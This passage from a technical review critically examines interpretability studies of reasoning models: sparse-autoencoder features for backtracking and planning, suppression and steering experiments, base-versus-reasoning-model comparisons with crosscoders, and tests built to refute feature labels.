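Cheng and colleagues also removed features, but chose them by overall activity. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in two modes, one with its normal reasoning and one with the reasoning section forced to stay empty, and trained a separate SAE with 65,536 features on layer 13 for each mode. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens and suppressed the three features with the highest totals on easy problems, one at a time and only while the model was reasoning.

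| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", "hmm" and similar markers, per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Words such as "might" and "possibly", per 1,000 tokens | +9.3 | −4.2 | −1.0 |
| Formatted mathematics, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
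| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues labelled feature 4416 "Reasoning Monitor", and suppressing it reduced the markers of reflection. But suppressing feature 28634 increased them. They interpret the increase as compensation, in which the model adds phrases such as "Let me think" because its main reasoning feature is blocked. Suppressing a feature does little to test its label if either a decrease or an increase can be interpreted as consistent with that label.

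They also conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, but a general breakdown in the model's output would explain the table just as well. A model stuck in a repetitive loop may never box an answer. Spreading the same number of formulas over text five times as long would also cut their density to a fifth.

Cheng and colleagues suppressed the most active features, which makes a breakdown more likely. Feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations among the top 20 features on easy problems, and for all 100 on hard problems. Removing a feature that dominant would probably disrupt the model whatever its role. They did not suppress random features for comparison, or equally active features with unrelated labels. They tried suppression at 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% but don't say which level the table shows, and they report no accuracy. The experiment shows that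 the model depends on these three features, but not that it depends on them for reasoning in particular.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known removal experiment on planning, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that, unlike reasoning models, answers without first writing a long reasoning trace. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

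Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to build an attribution graph for the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the team had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end of that line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that suppressing "rabbit" at the line break gave a line that ended in "habit", and injecting "green" there gave a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The interventions changed the final word only when made at the line break.

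A feature that only promotes a word could not easily produce these results. "Rabbit" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the features are not reacting to a word in the text. If they only raised the score of "rabbit", the model would write it straight away, but it wrote several other words first, and the features affected those too. They helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them gave a transition that suited "habit". But "wait" comes immediately after the features that promote it, so promoting the word and deciding to reconsider look the same.

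Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. This shows only that the features can produce a plan. The evidence that the model relies on them comes from the suppression experiment, which went further than removing the features by pushing them below zero. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they describe their case studies as selected successes.

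Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows what happens when a feature only promotes a word. He tried the experiment on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one of them, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match. He had chosen features by the words they promote, which could have missed a plan stored in another form, so he also replaced the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. Jacopin treats his results as a limit on where the Claude 3.5 Haiku finding applies, since that model is far larger.

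Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words rhyming with "night" and also on the line break where the model could plan such a rhyme. The matching feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not fire on the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a specific later word and shapes the words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where the model had failed made it more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. In rhyming couplets, however, steering the larger models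 towards a new rhyme changed the final word in about 40% of cases, but the words before it led up to the new rhyme no better than those in the original line had.

These experiments test whether a model chooses a word a few tokens in advance, but a plan in a reasoning trace consists of steps. A comparable experiment would suppress a feature before the model writes its plan and check whether it then carries out different steps.

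## Comparing reasoning models with their base models

Removing a feature can show that a reasoning model relies on it, but not whether reasoning training created the feature or taught the model to use one the base model already had. Results from three studies seem to conflict on this question.

- Galichin and colleagues report that their reasoning features appear only after reasoning training.
- Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, find a direction in a base model that makes the reasoning model backtrack.
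- Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the training. In their view, reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

### SAEs fine-tuned in stages

Galichin and colleagues first trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a large collection of general text. They then continued training it in steps, switching either the text to reasoning traces or the model to the distilled one at each step. Each step used 30% as many tokens as training an SAE from scratch. After each step they looked for the 46 features they had verified by hand, and counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the new SAE.

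| Model | Text | Steps after the first SAE | Features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | None | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | One | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | One | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | Two (text, then model) | 60% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | Two (model, then text) | 51% |

Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the features emerge only through reasoning training. But in the second row, an SAE fine-tuned on the reasoning model with ordinary text also contains none of the features, even though the researchers found them in that model's activations. The zero for the base model on ordinary text is therefore not evidence about whether the base model has them.

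The useful comparison is between the rows with reasoning traces, where about two of the 46 features appear with the base model and 23 to 28 with the reasoning model. The difference is large, but the SAEs for the reasoning model also had two steps of further training, while the SAE for the base model had one. Giving the base model's SAE a second step of training on reasoning traces would have made the comparison fairer.

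### Absent from the SAE or absent from the model

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In the toy SAE, feature 1 had the direction (1, 0, 0). A feature from another SAE would count as the same feature if its direction were (0.8, 0.6, 0), but not if it were (0.6, 0.8, 0). Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.6 would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. A feature that training rotated by 50 degrees would count as new. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss rotated features.

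The test also misses features that the reasoning model is known to have. Even SAEs fine-tuned on the reasoning model and reasoning traces lacked at least 40% of the verified features, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning an SAE instead of training one from scratch. The 4% should therefore be compared with 60%, not 100%.

Some of the loss could come from the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on a small model with the same data and different seeds. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight, and some of these unmatched features had clear, high-scoring descriptions. The type of SAE that Galichin and colleagues used was more stable in these tests, but its features still depended on the seed.

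Gerasimov and colleagues suggest why a feature can vanish while the information remains. They found that unstable features can belong to a small group of dimensions that every SAE recovers but splits into different features. For example, three perpendicular directions can each have a similarity of 0.58 with (1, 0, 0). None would count as a match, but a combination of the three reproduces it exactly. The staged experiment is therefore decent evidence that the base model does not represent these features along the same single directions, but it can't show that the base model lacks the information.

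### A direction from the base model

Ward and colleagues looked for a direction without using an SAE. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these same traces and computed

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation over all the traces)

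"Shortly before" means roughly 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, a window that usually covers the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself, and those from layer 10 of 32 worked best.

Adding the base-model vector v to the reasoning model's activations reliably made it write more backtracking words. A vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations had about as strong an effect, and its cosine similarity with v was about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that reasoning training trained the model to backtrack in response to it.

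Ward and colleagues tested two other explanations for the steering results described earlier. First, any strong push might make a model write "wait". They tried random noise, the average activation, a general strengthening of the activations, and vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. Noise produced some extra "wait", but v had a much larger effect than any of these. Second, v might simply promote the word. When they converted the base model's layer-10 vector directly into logits, it did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

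The main weakness is that backtracking is measured by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". Ward and colleagues checked sentences containing "wait" against GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o classed 63% of these sentences as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest setting in this comparison. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%, partly because GPT-4o put some real backtracking under other headings, such as uncertainty. Either way, the rise in "wait" probably overstates the rise in backtracking.

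Also, v would not make a good backtracking detector, because it is present on many tokens throughout a trace, including where the model does not backtrack, and is sometimes missing where the model does. Ward and colleagues suspect that v is one of several signals the model combines. In an online summary, they say that they do not know what concept it represents and that tests of whether it means "uncertainty" were inconclusive. They studied only one pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

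Hu and colleagues found independent support in a different distilled model. Except for input from template features, the hesitation features in their attribution graph for "Wait" received information from the tokens through the base model's own computation. So the features that produce "wait" may be new even though they respond to information the base model already computes.

Hu and colleagues also had a language model classify 7,000 of the features that training added. It labelled only 8.6% as being about reasoning, 37% as being about technical subjects, and 48% as features that any language model might have. The classification is rough, but it suggests that reasoning aloud accounts for a small part of what distillation changes.

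### Base-only, shared and reasoning-only features

A crosscoder allows a more direct comparison. The usual score compares the lengths of a feature's two directions, one per model:

score = ½ · (1 + (length in reasoning model − length in base model) / the larger of the two)

A score near 1 means only the reasoning model uses the feature, near 0 means only the base model does, and near 0.5 means both do. If the lengths are 1 for the reasoning model and 0.05 for the base model, the score is 0.975 and the feature counts as reasoning-only.

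Troitskii and colleagues sorted their 50 "wait"-promoting and 50 suppressing features in this way. Both groups include many shared features. None of the promoting features is base-only, as expected, since the base model had not learned to write "wait" at these points. The suppressing group contains some base-only features and, more surprisingly, more reasoning-only features than the promoting group. They infer that reasoning training devotes many features to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it.

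They rightly ask readers to take this split "with a grain of salt". In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identify two ways this kind of crosscoder wrongly labels shared features as belonging to one model. Both come from its sparsity penalty, which grows with the length of each direction.

- In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes it there. Suppose the feature has length 3 in the reasoning model and 0.2 in the base model. With λ = 0.5 and a strength of 1, keeping the base direction costs 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while dropping it adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error. The crosscoder drops it, and the feature looks reasoning-only.
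- In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns two features for one concept, one for each model. The penalty is the same for this pair as for a single shared feature, so nothing in it discourages the split.

Minder and colleagues compared a small Gemma 2 base model with its chat version and found these problems in many of the supposedly chat-only features. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features and has no length penalty largely avoided them. Troitskii and colleagues used the penalty, so some of their reasoning-only features may well exist in the base model too.

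Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Crosscoders without the length penalty found a feature for the new behaviour in only four or five of them, depending on how many features they allowed to fire. A version that reserves part of its dictionary for differences between the models succeeded on all ten.

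### A base model that writes and a reasoning model that steers

Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the performance of reasoning models by steering their base models. For each of nine model pairs, they took the 5 to 15 groups that a small SAE had found in the reasoning model's sentences and trained one steering vector per group for the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's answers and, at the tokens where the two models disagreed, adjusted the vectors to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token.

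The resulting hybrid writes one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the group that is most active.
3. The hybrid adds that group's vector to the base model's activation, at a strength set by a small trained network, and the base model predicts the token again.

Step 1, the disagreement gate, turns on steering for about 5–12% of tokens with the models trained purely by reinforcement learning and 12–24% with the distilled ones. The base model generates the remaining tokens without steering.

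Venhoff and colleagues measure how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closes. On grade-school problems, for example, the base model of the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero pair scored 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%, so the hybrid closed 19.2 of 21.9 points, or 88%. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent, the share of the gap closed on that benchmark, and the average share closed over three mathematics benchmarks.

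| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed, MATH-500 | Gap closed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distilled** | | | | | |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B (Qwen) | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −2% |
| R1-Distill, 8B (Llama) | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
| R1-Distill, 14B (Qwen) | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 19% |
| R1-Distill, 32B (Qwen) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 20% |
| **Mixed training** | | | | | |
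| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 20% |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 68% |

The paper's headline figures are about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The 11% matches the table only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. Without it, the four distilled models average about 8%. Percentages also make the smallest models look better than they are, because the 0.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scores only 9 points higher than its base on MATH-500.

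The 32-billion-parameter models provide the cleanest comparison because all three start from the same base model and end at similar accuracy. On MATH-500, the hybrid closes 60% of the gap for the model trained purely by reinforcement learning and about 15% for the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has. Distillation has to change the behaviours themselves, because it makes a model imitate a teacher whose behaviours the base model may not have. They add that the figure for distilled models could instead be low because they failed to find good vectors.

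The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, and replacing any one part with a random choice reduced this. With a randomly chosen group at each disagreement, the hybrid closed 20–28% of the gap, and with random directions it did worse than the base model. Steering at random positions instead of at disagreements widened the gap by 8% for the smaller model and closed 28% of it for the larger one.

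These controls show that the vectors matter, but the gate does more than time the reasoning behaviours. It flags every token at which the base model is about to depart from the reasoning model, which would include a wrong digit in a sum. That may be why steering in the direction of an arbitrary group still closed a fifth or more of the gap. The prompts also differ, because only the reasoning models are told to reason step by step. A better prompt for the base models might close some of the gap without any steering.

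The result also has less to do with backtracking than it first appears, because most of the steering goes to calculating and organising the solution. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid's most-used groups have titles such as "Performing Calculations", "Answer Declaration" and "Step-by-Step Planning", and none of the top three for any of these models is named for checking or backtracking. The hybrid does still check or backtrack. In one printed example, it rejects its first estimate as too low, tries specific values and reaches the correct answer of 17, which the base model misses.

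### Training two models on the same data

The distilled models and the Open-Reasoner-Zero models also learned from different data, which could explain part of the difference. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided this problem by training two models from the same base on the same dataset. One learned to imitate complete reasoning traces, as distilled models do, and the other learned by reinforcement learning. They repeated this for several base models and used crosscoders to compare each trained model with its base.

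In every case the two models shared most features. Imitation produced many features that were nearly exclusive to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced few. These crosscoders use the same length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so both counts of exclusive features are probably too high. Because the penalty applies to both kinds of training, the difference between them is more trustworthy than either count.

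Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in one model pair and 16 in another that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected between 12.5% and 56% of its answers to questions that it had got wrong and the trained model had got right. The multiple-choice format weakens this evidence, because with four options, a random switch from a wrong answer to another option is correct a third of the time.

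### How far the answers agree

Ward and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both studied the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, and their results on it are compatible. Ward and colleagues could not make the base model backtrack by steering it, and Venhoff and colleagues could not close any of its accuracy gap with the reasoning model that way. Their findings seem to conflict because the two groups count different things as already present in the base model. Ward and colleagues count a representation that the reasoning model can use, while Venhoff and colleagues count a behaviour that the right steering can bring out of the base model. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have the representation but not the behaviour.

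Galichin and colleagues studied the same pair, and their result also fits if we drop the claim that the features exist only in reasoning models. Their features come from layer 19 and fire close to words such as "wait", whereas the direction Ward and colleagues found works best at layer 10, one sentence earlier. Training could have added the later features and left the earlier direction largely unchanged, as the graphs by Hu and colleagues also suggest. Even the earlier direction only narrowly passes the 0.7 threshold, at 0.74.

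It is still unclear how much of this applies beyond distilled models. Galichin, Ward, Troitskii and Hu and their colleagues all studied models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, and most of the steering and removal experiments on backtracking used such models too. These models learned R1's habit of writing "Wait" along with its mathematics, so a feature that looks new in them may reflect R1's style. If Venhoff and Shi and their colleagues are right, a model trained only by reinforcement learning would have far fewer new features, and a label such as "backtracking" would more often describe something its base model already represents. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the staged comparison on such a model and train a second SAE from a different seed to measure how many features disappear by chance.

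## Tests built to refute the labels

A feature's label can fit every passage that suggested it and still be wrong, so Ma and colleagues looked for cases that contradict labels. They took features that fire much more on reasoning than on other text, then tried to activate them with text that contains no reasoning and to silence them by rewording the reasoning. They found none that they would call a genuine reasoning feature. Their study is the most direct challenge so far to labels such as "planning" and "backtracking", although most of its detailed evidence concerns planning.

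### How sparsity can favour a word over reasoning

In Ma and colleagues' idealized model, the sparsity penalty suppresses a fixed cue such as the word "wait" much less than the varying part of the reasoning. They derive an upper bound on how much of the varying part an SAE can recover, and calculate how much it would actually keep in one example.

Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the varying part has the same energy (squared size), spread over 100 directions. The varying strengths are then typically about 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, the SAE reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero.

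- The cue falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 0.8² = 64% of its energy.
- A varying strength survives only if it is more than twice the typical size. Four or five of the 100 do, and each of them also loses 0.2. Together they keep about 1% of the energy.

The formula's upper limit for this case is 5.4%, several times what the SAE would really keep.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for the Top-K rule, but with a milder loss. An SAE with K = 5 would keep the whole cue and the four largest varying strengths, which hold a little under a quarter of the energy. Most of the SAEs in their experiments limit how many features fire rather than how strongly they fire, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to them.

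The result depends on the varying part having no steady direction of its own. If giving up a method always pushed the activation the same way, that push would be a fixed cue, and the SAE could keep it. Ward and colleagues found a direction that appears shortly before backtracking and makes it more frequent without directly promoting "wait", so at least part of the behaviour may have a steady direction.

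### What a genuine reasoning feature has to do

To count as genuine, a reasoning feature must fire mainly on reasoning, not fire merely because phrases such as "therefore" appear in other text, and keep firing when the reasoning is reworded. Reasoning here includes deduction, counterfactual thinking and deliberate planning, and is defined by the computation rather than the wording. These requirements suit a feature for reasoning in general. A backtracking feature should not fire during an ordinary deduction, so a fair test of that label would replace "reasoning" with "backtracking" in all three requirements.

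The candidates are the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d in each of 22 configurations. The 14 main configurations combine each of seven model layers with each of two sets of reasoning traces, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. Six more use other models, and two rank the features differently. The only reasoning model used is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. The others are Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, the distilled model's base.

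In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions, so most candidates seem tied to one kind of text. The top features of Llama 3.1 8B had an average d of 0.85 and 1.02 on the two sets of traces. These averages were higher than its distilled version's, though the two models' layers and SAEs differ.

### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

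Ma and colleagues tested whether a feature stays inactive when the tokens it usually fires on are inserted into other text. They found the single tokens, pairs and triples on which each feature fires most strongly, then inserted them into 64-token passages from the Pile in eight ways. The simplest puts three of the feature's ten strongest tokens at the start of the passage. Others scatter the tokens, replace random words with them, or insert them with the words that usually come before them.

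They then used Cohen's d to compare each feature's peak strength in 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, and classified it by the token-insertion method that affected it most.

| Class | Effect of inserted tokens | 14 main configurations | Distilled model, mathematics | Distilled model, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 44% | 46% | 25% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 12% | 14% |
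| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 23% | 41% |

The effect also had to be statistically significant, at p < 0.01 for the two stronger classes and p < 0.05 for the weak one. Across the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of features reacted at least weakly. In the other eight configurations, the share ranged from 43% (for Gemma 2 models) to 96%.

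These totals include weak effects. At a d of 0.2, a passage with the inserted tokens has barely more than a 50% chance of activating the feature more strongly than a passage without them. Counting only medium and large effects lowers the average share from 74% to 56%.

The inserted tokens also don't always activate a feature as strongly as reasoning text does. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report that inserting tokens raises the average activation strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But a few very strong features dominate those averages. The median rises only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text. This layer reacted least to inserted tokens, so the gap may be smaller in other layers.

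A more serious limit is that the experiment shows certain words are enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature needs them. A true backtracking feature might react to "wait" because the word usually signals backtracking, and react just as strongly to backtracking phrased differently. Only rewording the reasoning can distinguish such a feature from one that detects just the word, and Ma and colleagues did this only for features that the inserted tokens had not activated. We therefore don't know whether roughly three quarters of their candidates would fire on reasoning without their usual words. Those features fail the requirement to ignore borrowed phrases, but some could still be useful detectors.

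A feature can resist the inserted tokens and still depend on wording. In the distilled model with general questions, 69% of the candidates have more than half of their activity on 30 tokens, yet 41% count as context-dependent. One likely reason is that some features fire on common words such as "I" only within a certain phrase, so inserting the word alone doesn't activate them.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

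The features that did not respond to the inserted tokens went through a harder, four-step test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to refute their labels. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) had used sentences similar to a feature's own examples to expose overly broad explanations.

1. Gemini receives the feature's strongest tokens and phrases, a few reasoning passages on which it fires, and its strength on every token. It then proposes a linguistic or structural pattern that the feature might detect.
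2. It writes five passages that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning passages that keep the content and change the wording.
3. The researchers run the passages through the model under study. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half its highest strength on reasoning text. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the strength stays below 5% of that maximum.
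4. The cycle repeats until there are three of each, or for at most ten rounds. Gemini then writes a final interpretation and classifies the feature.

If a feature's highest strength on reasoning text is 100, a false positive has to activate it above 50 and a paraphrase has to keep it below 5. These thresholds are strict, since a paraphrase that only halves the strength does not count.

In an earlier version of the paper, the language model wrote new reasoning that avoided the pattern instead of paraphrasing the feature's own examples. A feature for one specific behaviour could fail to activate on such text because the behaviour was absent, so the paraphrases make the test fairer.

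Ma and colleagues applied the procedure to 248 features, taking at most 20 from each main configuration. Gemini classified none as genuine and 236 as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 features from the remaining configurations had the same outcome.

Counterexamples were usually easy to find. Three quarters of the features needed only one or two rounds of search, so at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind succeeded. The search for three features ran to the tenth round, which suggests that it was less successful. These figures cover 153 features, not 248, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference.

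### A feature for "First, I need to"

Ma and colleagues published the passages for all 20 features that they tested in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using the general questions. Feature 4010 fires on the working for simple sums, such as finding how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more. Gemini produced these counterexamples:

| No reasoning, but the feature fired | Reworded reasoning on which it stayed silent |
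|---|---|
| "First, I need to unlock the front door", then remarks about an old lock and a long trip | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", then the sum 7 + 2 = 9 |
| "First, I need to wipe the table", then remarks about crumbs and paper towels | Dividing 9 cookies among 3 friends gives 3 each |
| "First, I need to put on my heavy coat", then remarks about the cold and a walk to the shops | Taking the 1 stamp Lily lost from her 6 leaves 5 |

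Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on the "I" in it. The feature fired at a strength of about 677 whether the phrase was about planning a solution or wiping a table.

These passages rule out the label "reasoning", but they are weaker evidence against "planning". Someone who says they first need to unlock the door is also stating a step before carrying it out. The rewordings drop the announced steps and go straight to the calculation, so a planning feature arguably should not activate on them.

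Other examples have the same weakness. One passage that Gemini wrote as non-reasoning for feature 6048 introduces an answer to a question about sourdough and then plans it, with the words "I need to identify the core biological processes of fermentation". Another, for feature 14872, describes checking which car tyre looks low against the recommended pressure, which many people would call reasoning.

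Feature 1148 provides cleaner evidence. It fires when the model says that it will "break down" a problem, so a person might well label it "planning". But it also fires on a description of a corporate safety manual that breaks down emergency protocols, and it doesn't fire on a paraphrase in which the writer promises to "split the big task into smaller bits". This suggests that the feature responds to vocabulary rather than to planning.

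None of the 20 interpretations concerns backtracking or verification, perhaps partly because the passages were so short. Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, which their appendix describes as truncation. If they kept the start of each trace, the passages would mostly contain the model restating the problem and announcing a plan, because it has rarely tried a method by then, let alone abandoned one. Contrastive selection on such text would favour phrases like "First, I need to" over phrases about changing course.

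### How much depends on Gemini's judgment

Anyone can check the measured feature strengths, but Gemini's judgment determines whether a passage contains reasoning, whether a paraphrase preserves it, and what the final classification should be. The tyre and sourdough passages show that the judgment about whether a passage contains reasoning is open to dispute. The procedure also starts by looking for a linguistic or structural pattern, which may steer Gemini away from concluding that a feature tracks something deeper. As a safeguard, Ma and colleagues publish the interpretations and counterexamples for one configuration, but it does not involve the reasoning model.

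Gemini's classifications were least confident for the distilled reasoning model. Seven of the 12 features in the main configurations that Gemini did not classify as confounds with high confidence came from that model, and six of those seven were among the 20 features selected with mathematics traces. This is not evidence that any of the seven is genuine, but it would make sense for a person to examine them first.

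### The steering check

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three top-ranked mathematics features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, adding twice each feature's highest recorded strength. Converted into problems solved, the results are:

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 (of 30) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 75 |
| 1053 | 6 | 27 |
| 0 | 3 | 40 |
| 578 | 8 | 66 |

The conference abstract describes these as "minimal changes", and Ma and colleagues say in a summary for general readers that changing the features had little effect on the benchmarks. That description fits feature 578, but changing feature 1053 cut accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, a fall of nearly six standard errors. Guessing among four options would get about 50 questions right, and the model got only 27, so it probably failed to give a usable answer to many of them.

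A push of the same size in a random direction might have done the same damage, and the experiment did not test this, so the collapse does not show that feature 1053 matters for reasoning. Ma and colleagues treat steering as a supplement and point out that changes to wording alone can raise benchmark scores. They cite work in which putting "wait" in place of the end-of-reasoning marker improved results on competition mathematics.

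### Which features the result covers

All the candidate features were selected by contrasting two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues but ranked its features by Cohen's d, so the result doesn't show how the 46 features chosen with ReasonScore and checked by hand would perform on these tests. With two alternative rankings, tried on Gemma 3 4B, an even larger share of features reacted to inserted tokens (95% and 96%), but both rankings still contrast the same two kinds of text.

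There is little reason to expect the ReasonScore features to resist inserted words better, since the score rewards firing around ten particular words. Fang and colleagues, however, chose features by the words each feature promotes, and their labels describe what the model writes next. A feature could make a model change course without firing on text that describes a change of course, so these tests provide little evidence against such a label.

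In these tests, the models also read text they did not write, such as mathematics traces from Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. A feature that is active when a model decides to abandon its own method may not respond the same way when the model reads about someone else doing so. Testing this would require recording activations while the model works on a problem, then checking its later steps to see whether it changed course.

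Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single feature captures, and that some features may respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning behind it. Hu and colleagues' removal experiment, in which thousands of features together produced most of the "wait"s, fits the first possibility. If models represent backtracking this way, a label on any one feature would be wrong, but a classifier that uses many features might still detect the behaviour.

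### Could any feature pass?

The appendices contain no positive control, which would be a feature already known to track a meaning and so expected to pass. The result of zero out of 248 could therefore mean that none of the candidates is a genuine reasoning feature, or that the test rejects almost every feature.

The stopping rule makes the second possibility a practical concern. A feature that recognises two thirds of all reworded backtracking would miss, on average, about three of the ten paraphrases Gemini writes in two rounds. If its strength on those three fell below the 5% threshold, they would count as enough false negatives to refute it, even though it could be a useful detector. Reporting the share of paraphrases and false cues that each feature handles correctly would be more informative than reporting whether three counterexamples exist.

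Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, come closer to such a measure. They cite Ma and colleagues and argue that the problem lies partly in training SAEs on single tokens. They trained five SAEs on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 features and trained on a billion tokens of ordinary text. Two use the activations of single tokens, and the other three use the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. One of those three, Mean-Chunk, simply learns to reconstruct that average.

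Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature from each SAE and set a threshold at which the feature fires on at most 5% of ordinary documents. The language model then rewrote each of the other 100 passages in two ways, once keeping the reasoning but avoiding the words usually associated with it, and once keeping those words but removing the reasoning.

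The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the passages without the familiar words, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This is good evidence that a single SAE feature can detect backtracking without its usual words, and that training on longer stretches of text helps.

The size of the gap is less informative, because the test works against the token-level SAEs. The rewriting instructions called for removing the words that had activated those SAEs' features and adding them to the passages that contain no reasoning. They did not call for similar changes to words the Mean-Chunk feature might rely on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the test is anchored to the token-level SAEs.

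The combined score averages the share of reworded passages a feature detects and the share of false cues it rejects, so a feature that always fires, or never does, would score 50%. Across the five kinds of reasoning, the two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, worse than a feature that ignores the text. Versions of a chunk-level SAE that also learns to predict the neighbouring chunk scored between 59% and 64%, better but still far from reliable.

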